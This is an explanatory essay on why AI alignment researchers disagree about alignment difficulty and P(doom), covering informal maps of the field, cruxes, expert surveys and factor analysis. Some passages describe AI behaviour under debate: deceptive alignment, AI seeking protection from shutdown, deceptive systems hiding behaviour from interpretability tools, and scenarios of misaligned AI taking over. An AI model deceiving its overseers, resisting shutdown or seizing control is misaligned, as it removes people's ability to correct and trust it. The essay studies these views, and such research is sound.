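# Mapping disagreement among AI alignment researchers: Q methodology, factor analysis and argument maps

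## What the disagreement is and what it would take to explain it

AI alignment is research on how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. People who work on it disagree about how hard this is (alignment difficulty), how likely AI is to cause a permanent catastrophe, and why their views differ. Researchers have tried three structured methods for explaining the disagreement. Factor analysis infers a few hidden variables from people's answers to many survey questions. Q methodology groups people by how they rank a fixed set of statements. Argument mapping lays out which premises support or undercut which conclusions.

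Some of the dispute about how hard alignment is may come from people defining success differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts the problem as solved only if, among other things, people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents. By that standard, a world that stays safe by never building such agents has avoided the problem rather than solved it. Someone who would be content with avoiding it will naturally call the task easier.

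### How far apart the estimates are

P(doom), or "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

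Those four are fairly close together. The outliers in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) are the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. LeCun considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes calls a P(doom) of 50% or less "bizarrely over-optimistic".

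The figures do not all refer to the same event, though. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while Amodei's wording would also fit disasters that people survive. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that definitions, time horizons and conditions vary too much for easy comparison. Conditions are the easiest of these to miss. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. This does not give a P(doom) unless Christiano also says how likely it is that someone will build it under that condition.

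Another difficulty is that the same person can give very different estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes a personal estimate of more than 50% that Hinton gave in 2024, but Hinton usually says 10% to 20%. Hinton has also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". The economist Tim Harford (2026) is more dismissive in *The problem with P(doom)*, describing P(doom) as a number people make up when it becomes frustrating to keep the many parts of the question in mind.

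Harford's complaint seems right about small differences. There is no point in explaining why one person says 10% and another says 20% when one person can say both 15% and "more than 50%". But 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1. Loose wording seems unlikely to explain all of that gap, so there is probably a real difference in belief.

### Two informal maps

Simon Fraser University's page sorts people by their reasoning rather than their numbers, based on whether they think external control of AI is sufficient, achievable with effort, inadequate or hopeless. That amounts to a guess that this belief matters most. Alignment researchers have discussed two other guesses more.

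Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, sorted the field into five groups in *Five clusters of alignment researchers*. The table condenses Ngo's descriptions.

| Cluster | View of the risk | Kind of work | Central members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | P(doom) very high, from intuitions about instrumental convergence, deceptive alignment and so on | Very different from mainstream machine learning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
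| Structural risk | Doom more likely than not, through systemic risks, interactions among many AI systems, and selective forces outside gradient descent | Often fairly continuous with mainstream machine learning, but unusually speculative | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
| Constellation | More optimistic than the MIRI and structural risk clusters; focuses on power-seeking AI | More speculative or conceptual than mainstream machine learning | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
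| Prosaic | Short timelines in general; sceptical of theoretical or conceptual arguments | Empirical machine learning and the scaling hypothesis | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Mainstream | Typically more concerned about misuse than misalignment, but worried about both | Closest to mainstream machine learning; aims at robustly valuable research, not at specific threat models | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

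MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Constellation is a coworking space. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from shutdown. Deceptive alignment means that a system behaves well during training but has other goals. Selective forces outside gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, would include market competition. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger models and more computation will bring most of the progress.

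Ngo called any such division "very lossy" and judged the five groups to be roughly equal in size only "on a gut level". Ngo also indicates a level of P(doom) for only the first three groups and mentions timelines for only the prosaic one. So the typology doesn't show whether a prosaic researcher and a Constellation researcher disagree about the danger or only about which research is worth doing.

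Other people group researchers differently. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog described two especially influential scenes. One is around MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI, and its members have a high P(doom) and want to stop AI development. The other includes Constellation, Redwood Research, the evaluation group METR and Anthropic, whereas Ngo had separated Amodei, who runs Anthropic, from Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. One person who replied to aog would have made Anthropic, Constellation and Google DeepMind three separate clusters, and another would have merged Constellation and Google DeepMind.

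Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, proposed a split into two camps in November 2022. Borrowing terms from Judaism, Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, contrasted an "Orthodox" branch around Yudkowsky and MIRI with a "Reform" branch that included Aaronson. The post lists eight differences. Four concern how the danger works:

- Orthodox thinkers expect a few elite engineers to decide humanity's fate within a decade or two. Reform thinkers see AI as one civilizational risk among several, all bound up with each other.
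- Orthodox thinkers worry almost entirely about a deceptive AI agent with goals of its own. Reform thinkers worry at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon, and expect that danger sooner.
- Orthodox thinkers fear a jump from harmless-looking to murderous within hours or days. Reform thinkers fear a slow disaster that well-informed people see coming for decades and cannot organise to prevent.
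- Orthodox thinkers believe that a superintelligence could work out how to take over the world by thought alone. Reform thinkers expect it to need a stable power source, robust interfaces to the physical world and probably human allies.

The other four are about what to do. Reform thinkers, as Aaronson describes them, want broad public support and the backing of mainstream science, and they study existing systems to get feedback from reality. They also fear that a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop anyone from building a misaligned AI, would cause the calamity it was meant to prevent. Orthodox thinkers supposedly see little value in outreach or in work on existing systems, reject the norms of mainstream science as too slow, and talk a lot about pivotal acts.

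Six months later, in the talk slides *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) used the label more narrowly, for a research strategy. The strategy is to start where progress is possible, whatever the worry, and that requires either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory.

Readers quickly objected to the original list. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, defending the orthodox side, accepted the contrasts about engineers, outreach, deceptive agents and existing systems as lopsided but basically right, and called the other four mischaracterizations. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of takeoffs lasting something like six months, and that orthodox thinkers also worry about pivotal acts going wrong and would love mainstream science to join in. Another reader sided with reform on five points, orthodoxy on two and neither on one. A third, in *Benefits/Risks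 of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing*, reported a six-to-two split and doubted that opinion fell into two clusters or along a single spectrum.

Mixed scores like these do not refute Aaronson, because even a single attitude underlying all eight opinions would shape them imperfectly, and most people would land on the "wrong" side once or twice. The reader with the six-to-two split later granted that views correlate, often for sensible reasons: people who expect current neural networks to scale to human-level AI are keener on alignment research with existing models.

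A forum commenter who was thinking about questions for future surveys pointed out that Aaronson's label combines different beliefs, such as one about the duty to win over the public and one about the value of studying existing systems. Putting them on one axis is reasonable if they correlate, but nobody had checked whether they do. The commenter wanted a survey to ask about many specific beliefs separately, and then a factor analysis of the answers.

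### Cruxes

A correlation would still not show which belief people's conclusions depend on. The rationalist community, from which much of this debate comes, calls such a belief a "crux". *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. Suppose two people disagree about whether schoolchildren should wear uniforms. They look for another statement they disagree about, such that each would change their mind about uniforms if they changed their mind about that statement. The statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes.

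Here, a crux is a belief that, if a person changed it, would substantially change their conclusion. Sabien's definition requires a full reversal of opinion, which is too strict when opinions are expressed as probabilities. A shared crux is a crux for both sides on which they disagree, so settling it would narrow the gap between them.

Ruth and Omar, two invented researchers, each calculate P(doom) by multiplying three probabilities. Every probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

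| Step | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone builds superintelligent AI this century | 90% | 90% |
| Its developers fail to align it | 50% | 90% |
| The failure ends in permanent catastrophe | 40% | 90% |
| P(doom) | 18% | 73% |

Whether anyone builds superintelligence is a crux for both. If they lowered its probability to 10%, Ruth's P(doom) would fall to 2% and Omar's to 8%. But they agree on that probability, so it explains none of the gap between them. Alignment difficulty is also a crux for both, and here they disagree. If Ruth adopted Omar's 90%, her P(doom) would rise by 14 points, to 32%. If Omar adopted Ruth's 50%, his would fall by 32 points, to about 41%. The change is more than twice as large for Omar because he is surer that a failure would be fatal. Settling the question would narrow the 55-point gap to about 23 points if Ruth turned out to be right, and only to about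 41 if Omar did.

Gregory Lewis (2017) made a similar point against double crux in *Contra double crux*, arguing that shared cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. Cruxes can be asymmetric, or the two sides can agree that a consideration matters but disagree about how much. CFAR's own guide allows for a person with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind. If AI risk is like that, a search for the one belief behind the dispute will fail, and it would be better to estimate how much of the disagreement each belief accounts for.

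People sometimes identify a possible crux in actual arguments. Kokotajlo replied to Aaronson's point about the limits of pure intelligence by asking how hard it would be for a misaligned AI to find human allies, and added, "I think that might be the crux."

### Three questions and three tests

People often run together three questions that need different evidence.

The question of which beliefs go together is about correlations between answers. Height and weight, for example, correlate among adults, and a statistician could summarise both with a single factor, "size".

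The question of which people think alike is about groups, and a factor does not imply that groups exist. Adults vary in size without dividing into a large type and a small type. Alignment researchers could likewise spread evenly from orthodox to reform without forming two camps.

Neither correlations between beliefs nor groups of researchers with similar views can show which belief drives a conclusion. Suppose everyone with a high P(doom) also thought public outreach was pointless. Someone who became convinced that outreach was worthwhile might still have the same P(doom).

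A belief has to pass three tests before it can count as an explanation of the disagreement.

1. Does the belief separate the sides?
2. Would changing it change the conclusion?
3. Does the finding recur with other people, other questions and later dates?

Separation is the easiest to check, and plausible candidates can fail it. A LessWrong user in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* thought that most people in AI safety, whatever their camp, are wary of public outreach, and that all of them want mainstream scientists to take the risk seriously. If so, two of Aaronson's eight contrasts don't separate the camps. The same user thought the other six pointed, at best, to an older disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

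A one-time survey can't show that changing a belief would change a person's conclusion, because the conclusion may have shaped the belief. For example, someone who already expects doom may find a sudden takeover more plausible for that reason. Researchers can ask people what would change their minds, though people may misjudge this. They can also ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some event does or does not happen. Or they can wait until the event happens and see whether people's estimates change.

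Recurrence matters because one person chose whom and what to include in each of these maps. A factor analysis of Aaronson's eight contrasts could only find patterns among what Aaronson thought to list, and one commenter quickly pointed out that the probability of extinction was missing. Dates matter at least as much, because someone who gives the same answer about research on "actually-existing systems" at two different dates may be expressing two different beliefs. When Aaronson wrote, the examples were GPT-3, LaMDA and DALL-E 2, and orthodox thinkers could regard their dangers as trivial. By September 2026, Axios was reporting a year of leaps in autonomy, cyber capability and AI's contribution to AI research.

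## Surveys that count how many experts hold each view

Most evidence about what experts think of AI risk comes from ordinary surveys, in which researchers count how many people gave each answer to each question. These counts show how widely opinions vary, but not which opinions go together, and they show little about which ones lead people to their conclusions.

### Asking for the probability of extinction

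The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from 2023. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them, a response rate of about 15%. Each participant got a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team test different wordings. Nearly all participants answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

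| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause should be no more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the question about losing control got higher numbers. Chance differences between the groups who received each question probably don't explain this, because the medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. People may find a catastrophe more plausible when the question describes how it would happen.

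Wording had a larger effect on timelines. Participants collectively gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Answers about tasks also varied with the question's format. Participants who were given probabilities and asked for years reached 50% after 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached it after 34.

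In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of rare events. The AI researchers' median of 5% might therefore stand for a much smaller probability, though AI Impacts doubts it, since someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. That seems right to me for the median, but it doesn't explain why the graduates' answers varied so much.

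People who fear AI may also have been more likely to respond. However, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which depends more on the highest estimates.

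Repeating the survey also gives a rough test of one possible crux, whether short timelines drive fear of extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. If short timelines strongly drove fear of extinction, that fear should have grown. But the mean for the general extinction question only rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the question about losing control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. However, the waves had different participants, and other events may have reassured people. Participants who did their undergraduate studies in Asia also expected such machines 11 years earlier than the rest and had a higher median for extinction, which hints that the two beliefs are linked.

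Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment difficulty. Participants read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would do exactly what people asked, even where the result is not what they meant. In response, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Respondents could call the problem harder than others in AI without thinking it as hard as alignment researchers do. Ruth and Omar, the two invented researchers who put the chance of failing to align superintelligence at 50% and 90%, could both have given that answer.

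### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that AI Impacts treated its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They say this hides the variety and uncertainty of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk.

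In June and July 2024, researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question, which people answered in their own words, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

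This does not contradict AI Impacts' results. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The ranking also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately from existential risk. Merging the two would give up to 7.4%, just ahead of jobs, but it would be equally reasonable to merge malicious use with misuse, which would put that pair far ahead of everything else.

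AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the survey. If we count only people who reached the end of each survey, the response rates are about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts.

I think the objection to probabilities is half right. Grace and colleagues found and reported a wide range of opinions, so asking for numbers need not hide variety. But respondents have to answer the question they are given, and the probability someone gives for extinction doesn't show whether the subject matters to them. It makes sense to start with people's own words to learn which beliefs a later study should ask about.

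### Letting experts see each other's answers

The Delphi method is designed to remove apparent disagreement that comes from people misunderstanding a question or not knowing each other's reasons. Experts answer anonymously and explain their answers. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the explanations, and the experts may revise their answers. This can be repeated for several rounds. People often use the method to build consensus, but it can also bring out disagreements, as in the two-round study of European AI governance by Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025).

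A much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of them completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to misaligned AI, and the experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the next five years.

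They did this under two assumptions. "Business as usual" meant no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" meant that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The table gives the experts' average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
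| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five still had a chance above 10%, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or some comparable intangible harm. A $100 billion loss is far short of extinction, so none of these figures is a P(doom). In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

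The two columns are more useful together for finding cruxes, because the same experts answered under both assumptions. For misalignment and competitive dynamics, the average probability was roughly half as high with the mitigations, so whether society makes a reasonable effort looks like a crux for many of them. It would explain disagreement only if experts differed about how likely that effort is, and Saeri and colleagues asked only about its consequences. They also described the mitigations briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

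The experts still disagreed about a lot after three rounds. On severity, they disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. They also rated how vulnerable various groups are and how much responsibility each has for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. They suggest adversarial collaboration for disputes that a Delphi study cannot resolve.

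### Surveys of alignment researchers

Alignment researchers are a small minority in surveys of the whole AI field. Only about 10% of AI Impacts' participants said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. It recruited them mainly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. People first rated statements about their own views, then predicted what the alignment community as a whole believed. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the two. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well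 as people.)

| Topic | Respondents' own views | Their prediction for the community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | Mostly disagreed | Would mostly agree |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | More hopeful than predicted | Would not be very hopeful |
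| Most promising research | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |

More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. This is compatible with their hopes for "significant progress", because such progress may fall well short of a solution.

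When respondents predicted their colleagues' views, they knew which research their colleagues found promising but misjudged their views on timelines. The informal maps by Ngo and Aaronson each show one insider's idea of what the community believes. If that pattern is typical, such maps may be right about who likes which research but wrong about the beliefs behind those preferences.

But this depends on whether AE Studio's respondents were representative of the field. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey because they found it long and the questions uninteresting, suspected that the respondents were mostly junior and less involved in the field. If so, the respondents might have predicted the community's views correctly and been wrong only about the sample's. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, that about 75% had done it for more than a year,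 and that they included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

The respondents were clearly doing alignment research, but most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. The list of their organisations doesn't help much, because one respondent was enough to put an organisation on it. I would treat the survey as evidence about the field's younger members.

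AE Studio grouped the research directions under headings such as "control", "make the AI solve it" and "theory work", and called them a "rough factor structure". They are not factors in the statistical sense, because AE Studio took them from an existing overview, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, and did not estimate them from the answers. So the results show that evaluations and interpretability are both popular, but not whether the same people like both.

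For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, and received 44 replies. He asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely it is that this loss of value will happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

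The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI systems going against their deployers' intentions. One respondent put both at about 2%, and another put both above 95%. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of the researchers at five leading organisations to answer more than 10% to something close to the research question. Only 11 of 19 did, so here too an insider had misjudged the field.

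Bensinger published each person's two answers together, which makes the survey more informative than its size suggests. Four of the people Bensinger quotes gave 50% to the question about intentions, but their answers about research were 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. The person who answered 20% explained that work on deployment matters a lot but did not count as technical research. That looks like a real difference in belief about what would help. However, the person who answered 10% said their 50% would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the intentions question. What looks like disagreement about research may therefore be partly a difference in how people read the question.

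Interviews make such misunderstandings easier to spot. Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven more or less accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, while two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so these counts are minimums. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised MIRI.

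A researcher can hold views from more than one of the informal camps. David Krueger, whom Ngo placed in the structural risk cluster, told McLean in an interview that the underlying problem is humanity's inability to coordinate. That fits Aaronson's "Reform" picture of a slow disaster that people fail to organise against. But Krueger also found it highly plausible that the world could go from a more or less preserved status quo to superhuman AI "running amok" in less than a month, which is much closer to the "Orthodox" fear.

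The most recent attempt is a set of 15 online polls run in 2026 by CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers answered 14 of the polls privately, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers of the EA Forum then cast 1,444 votes across all 15.

The panel and the public differed most over s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. The panel averaged +1.2 and the public −1.2 on whether s-risk work is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. But the gap probably reflects who was on the panel. Howie Lempel, a commenter, pointed out that about five of the 14 members seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two others focused on suffering. He argued that nobody would say half of the core researchers in alignment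 fit that description. CaML accepted the criticism.

Who took part is a less obvious explanation for the difference over deceptive AI. Among the public, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4. Some panellists said it would depend on details such as how strongly training pushes a model to hide.

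CaML also reported standard deviations, which measure how spread out the votes are. The public was most divided over whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. CaML's chart of the votes shows two camps on this question, which the standard deviation alone can't establish, because votes scattered evenly across the scale would also give a value of about 3. The comments suggest that many of those who agreed were comparing the attention non-humans get with how much is morally at stake, while many of those who disagreed were comparing it with what most people think, so both could be right. Under CaML's poll post, another commenter said their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

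### Same totals, opposite pairings

Even with perfect samples and clear questions, counting how many experts hold each view would leave out some information. Suppose two groups of 100 researchers are asked whether alignment is very hard and whether AI progress will be sudden.

| Answers | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard and sudden | 45 | 5 |
| Very hard but not sudden | 5 | 45 |
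| Not very hard but sudden | 5 | 45 |
| Neither | 45 | 5 |
| **Total "very hard"** | **50** | **50** |
| **Total "sudden"** | **50** | **50** |

In both Group A and Group B, half the members think alignment is very hard and half expect sudden progress. An ordinary report would give only these totals, so the groups would look identical even though the two beliefs are related in opposite ways. In Group A their correlation is +0.8, and a single underlying attitude might explain both. In Group B it is −0.8, and the people who expect sudden progress are mostly the ones who don't find alignment very hard. A two-camp map that pairs these beliefs would fit Group A fairly well but would put the wrong beliefs together for Group B.

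The totals for two questions limit how many respondents can hold both views. In AE Studio's survey, a little over 60% supported a pause or slowdown, and a little over 55% thought alignment should be more multidisciplinary. If the figures were exactly 60% and 55%, at least 15% of respondents would hold both views and at most 55% could. The two views could therefore be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated. The number of unknown correlations grows quickly as questions are added, since 24 questions have 24 totals but 276 pairs.

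Some surveys report how participants' answers to a few pairs of questions were related. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their participants thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most of the pessimists likewise gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Sorting participants into optimists and pessimists would therefore lose a lot of information about their views.

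O'Donovan and colleagues compared people who think AGI is inevitable with people who don't. The believers were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Because so few believers named those worries, the ones who want speed could be almost entirely different people, so these results don't show that people who fear extinction want faster development.

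O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding types of people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Another 29% were ambiguous, 21% were positive and almost 10% were sceptical. Totals for each answer cannot show these groups, but the groups are based on views about risks and benefits in general, not on the beliefs that divide alignment researchers.

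AE Studio looked for links between people's views and their personalities. It found, for example, that respondents who cared less about future rewards were slightly keener on theoretical alignment research. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in enthusiasm for theory. AE Studio described the project as exploratory, and anyone who checks many possible links will find a few like this by chance.

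### Data that others could reanalyse

Finding the other pairs requires each person's answers, and some of these are public. Saeri and colleagues have posted all the data from the Delphi study, but they would be awkward to use for this. Experts skipped the risks they didn't know about, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Far fewer may have rated both risks in a given pair. By the later rounds, the experts had also seen each other's answers, which could make their opinions look more closely connected than they were at first.

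AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, along with its code, in December 2024. Participants received a random selection of questions, which makes it hard to compare the same person's answers to different questions. If two questions each went to a random quarter of the 2,778 participants, only about 170 people would have answered both. Nobody answered more than one of the three extinction questions. The full list of questions in the UCL survey is public, along with a commentary on the responses.

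Bensinger's anonymised spreadsheet has complete pairs of answers for only two questions and 44 people. AE Studio's data looks the most promising because the raw answers are public and the same 125 or so alignment researchers rated both the research directions and the statements about timelines, capabilities and a pause. Field's survey of AI experts had slightly fewer respondents (111). A factor analysis of AE Studio's data could test whether researchers' preferences group in the same way as the headings in the *Shallow review*, and whether the research they prefer is related to their timelines.

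## Factor analysis of survey answers and Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Factor analysis takes the correlations between survey answers, which ordinary survey reports leave out, and looks for a few hidden variables that could produce them. Charles Spearman first applied it in 1904, to students' test scores. Nobody can observe a skill directly, but if one skill helps with several tests, scores on those tests will correlate. Beliefs about AI could work the same way. If a general distrust of AI systems leads people to expect deception, failed shutdowns and sudden takeovers, their answers about all three will correlate, and researchers could infer the distrust from that pattern.

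Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and reported two opposed worldviews, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. Judging that claim requires some understanding of how researchers derive factors from survey answers and what correlations can't show.

### From answers to factors

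The first step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of items and put the results in a table called the correlation matrix. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Graziotin et al., 2020) gives an example with five items. Items a, b and d correlate with each other at 0.73 or more, so they probably reflect the same thing. Item c hardly correlates with any of the others. Item e is harder to place, because it correlates at 0.46 with b but hardly at all with a or d. Sorting the items by eye is already awkward with five items, which have ten correlations, and nine items have 36.

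The second step is to fit a model in which each answer is a weighted sum of factors plus noise. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, gives the standard version, which in slightly different notation is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person *i*'s answer to item *j*, and $f_{i1}$ is that person's level on the first factor. The loading $\lambda_{j1}$ is how strongly the item is tied to that factor. The last term, $e_{ij}$, covers everything that affects only this answer, including misreadings and chance. The equation would be an ordinary linear regression if the factors had been measured.

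If every item and factor has a standard deviation of 1, and the factors don't correlate with each other, the loadings imply all the correlations between items. With a single factor, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 correlate at 0.30. With several factors, the correlation is the sum of these products, one for each factor. The software searches for loadings that come close to reproducing the correlations in the matrix. A squared loading is the share of an item's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained by that factor.

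Many researchers use a similar method, principal component analysis (PCA), for the same purpose. PCA builds weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the total variance as possible, without allowing for noise. Suppose five items correlate with each other at 0.36. Factor analysis gives each item a loading of 0.6, which reproduces the correlations exactly. PCA gives each a loading of about 0.70 on the first component, which would imply correlations of 0.49. The loadings are too high because PCA treats part of each item's noise as something the items share.

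The third step is to decide how many factors to keep. Each candidate has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it accounts for, in units of one item's variance. A popular rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Graziotin et al. point out that this rule tends to keep too many factors, though it is still the default in some software. Even unrelated items correlate a little by chance in a finite sample, so some eigenvalues will exceed 1 when there are no factors.

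Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this by comparing the real data with random data. In the version Dobriban describes, the researcher takes a table with one row per person and one column per item, and shuffles each column separately. Each item keeps the same set of answers, but any remaining correlation between items is due to chance. The researcher repeats this several times and keeps the first factor only if it is larger than the largest factor in most of the shuffled tables. The second factor must be larger than the second-largest in most of them, and so on until a factor fails the test. Horn compared the real data with the average of the random data, while later versions, according to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), often require a factor to exceed 95% of the random results.

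The two rules can give different results for real questionnaires. *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* reports a test of an Arabic personality questionnaire in which the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09. This was above 1 but below the 1.33 threshold from random data, so parallel analysis kept only four factors. The researchers extracted five anyway because the questionnaire is based on a five-factor theory.

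Parallel analysis also has limits. Dobriban shows that it works well when there are many items and each factor affects more than a few of them. With few items it may miss the smaller factors, which is a problem for surveys kept short so that busy researchers will finish them.

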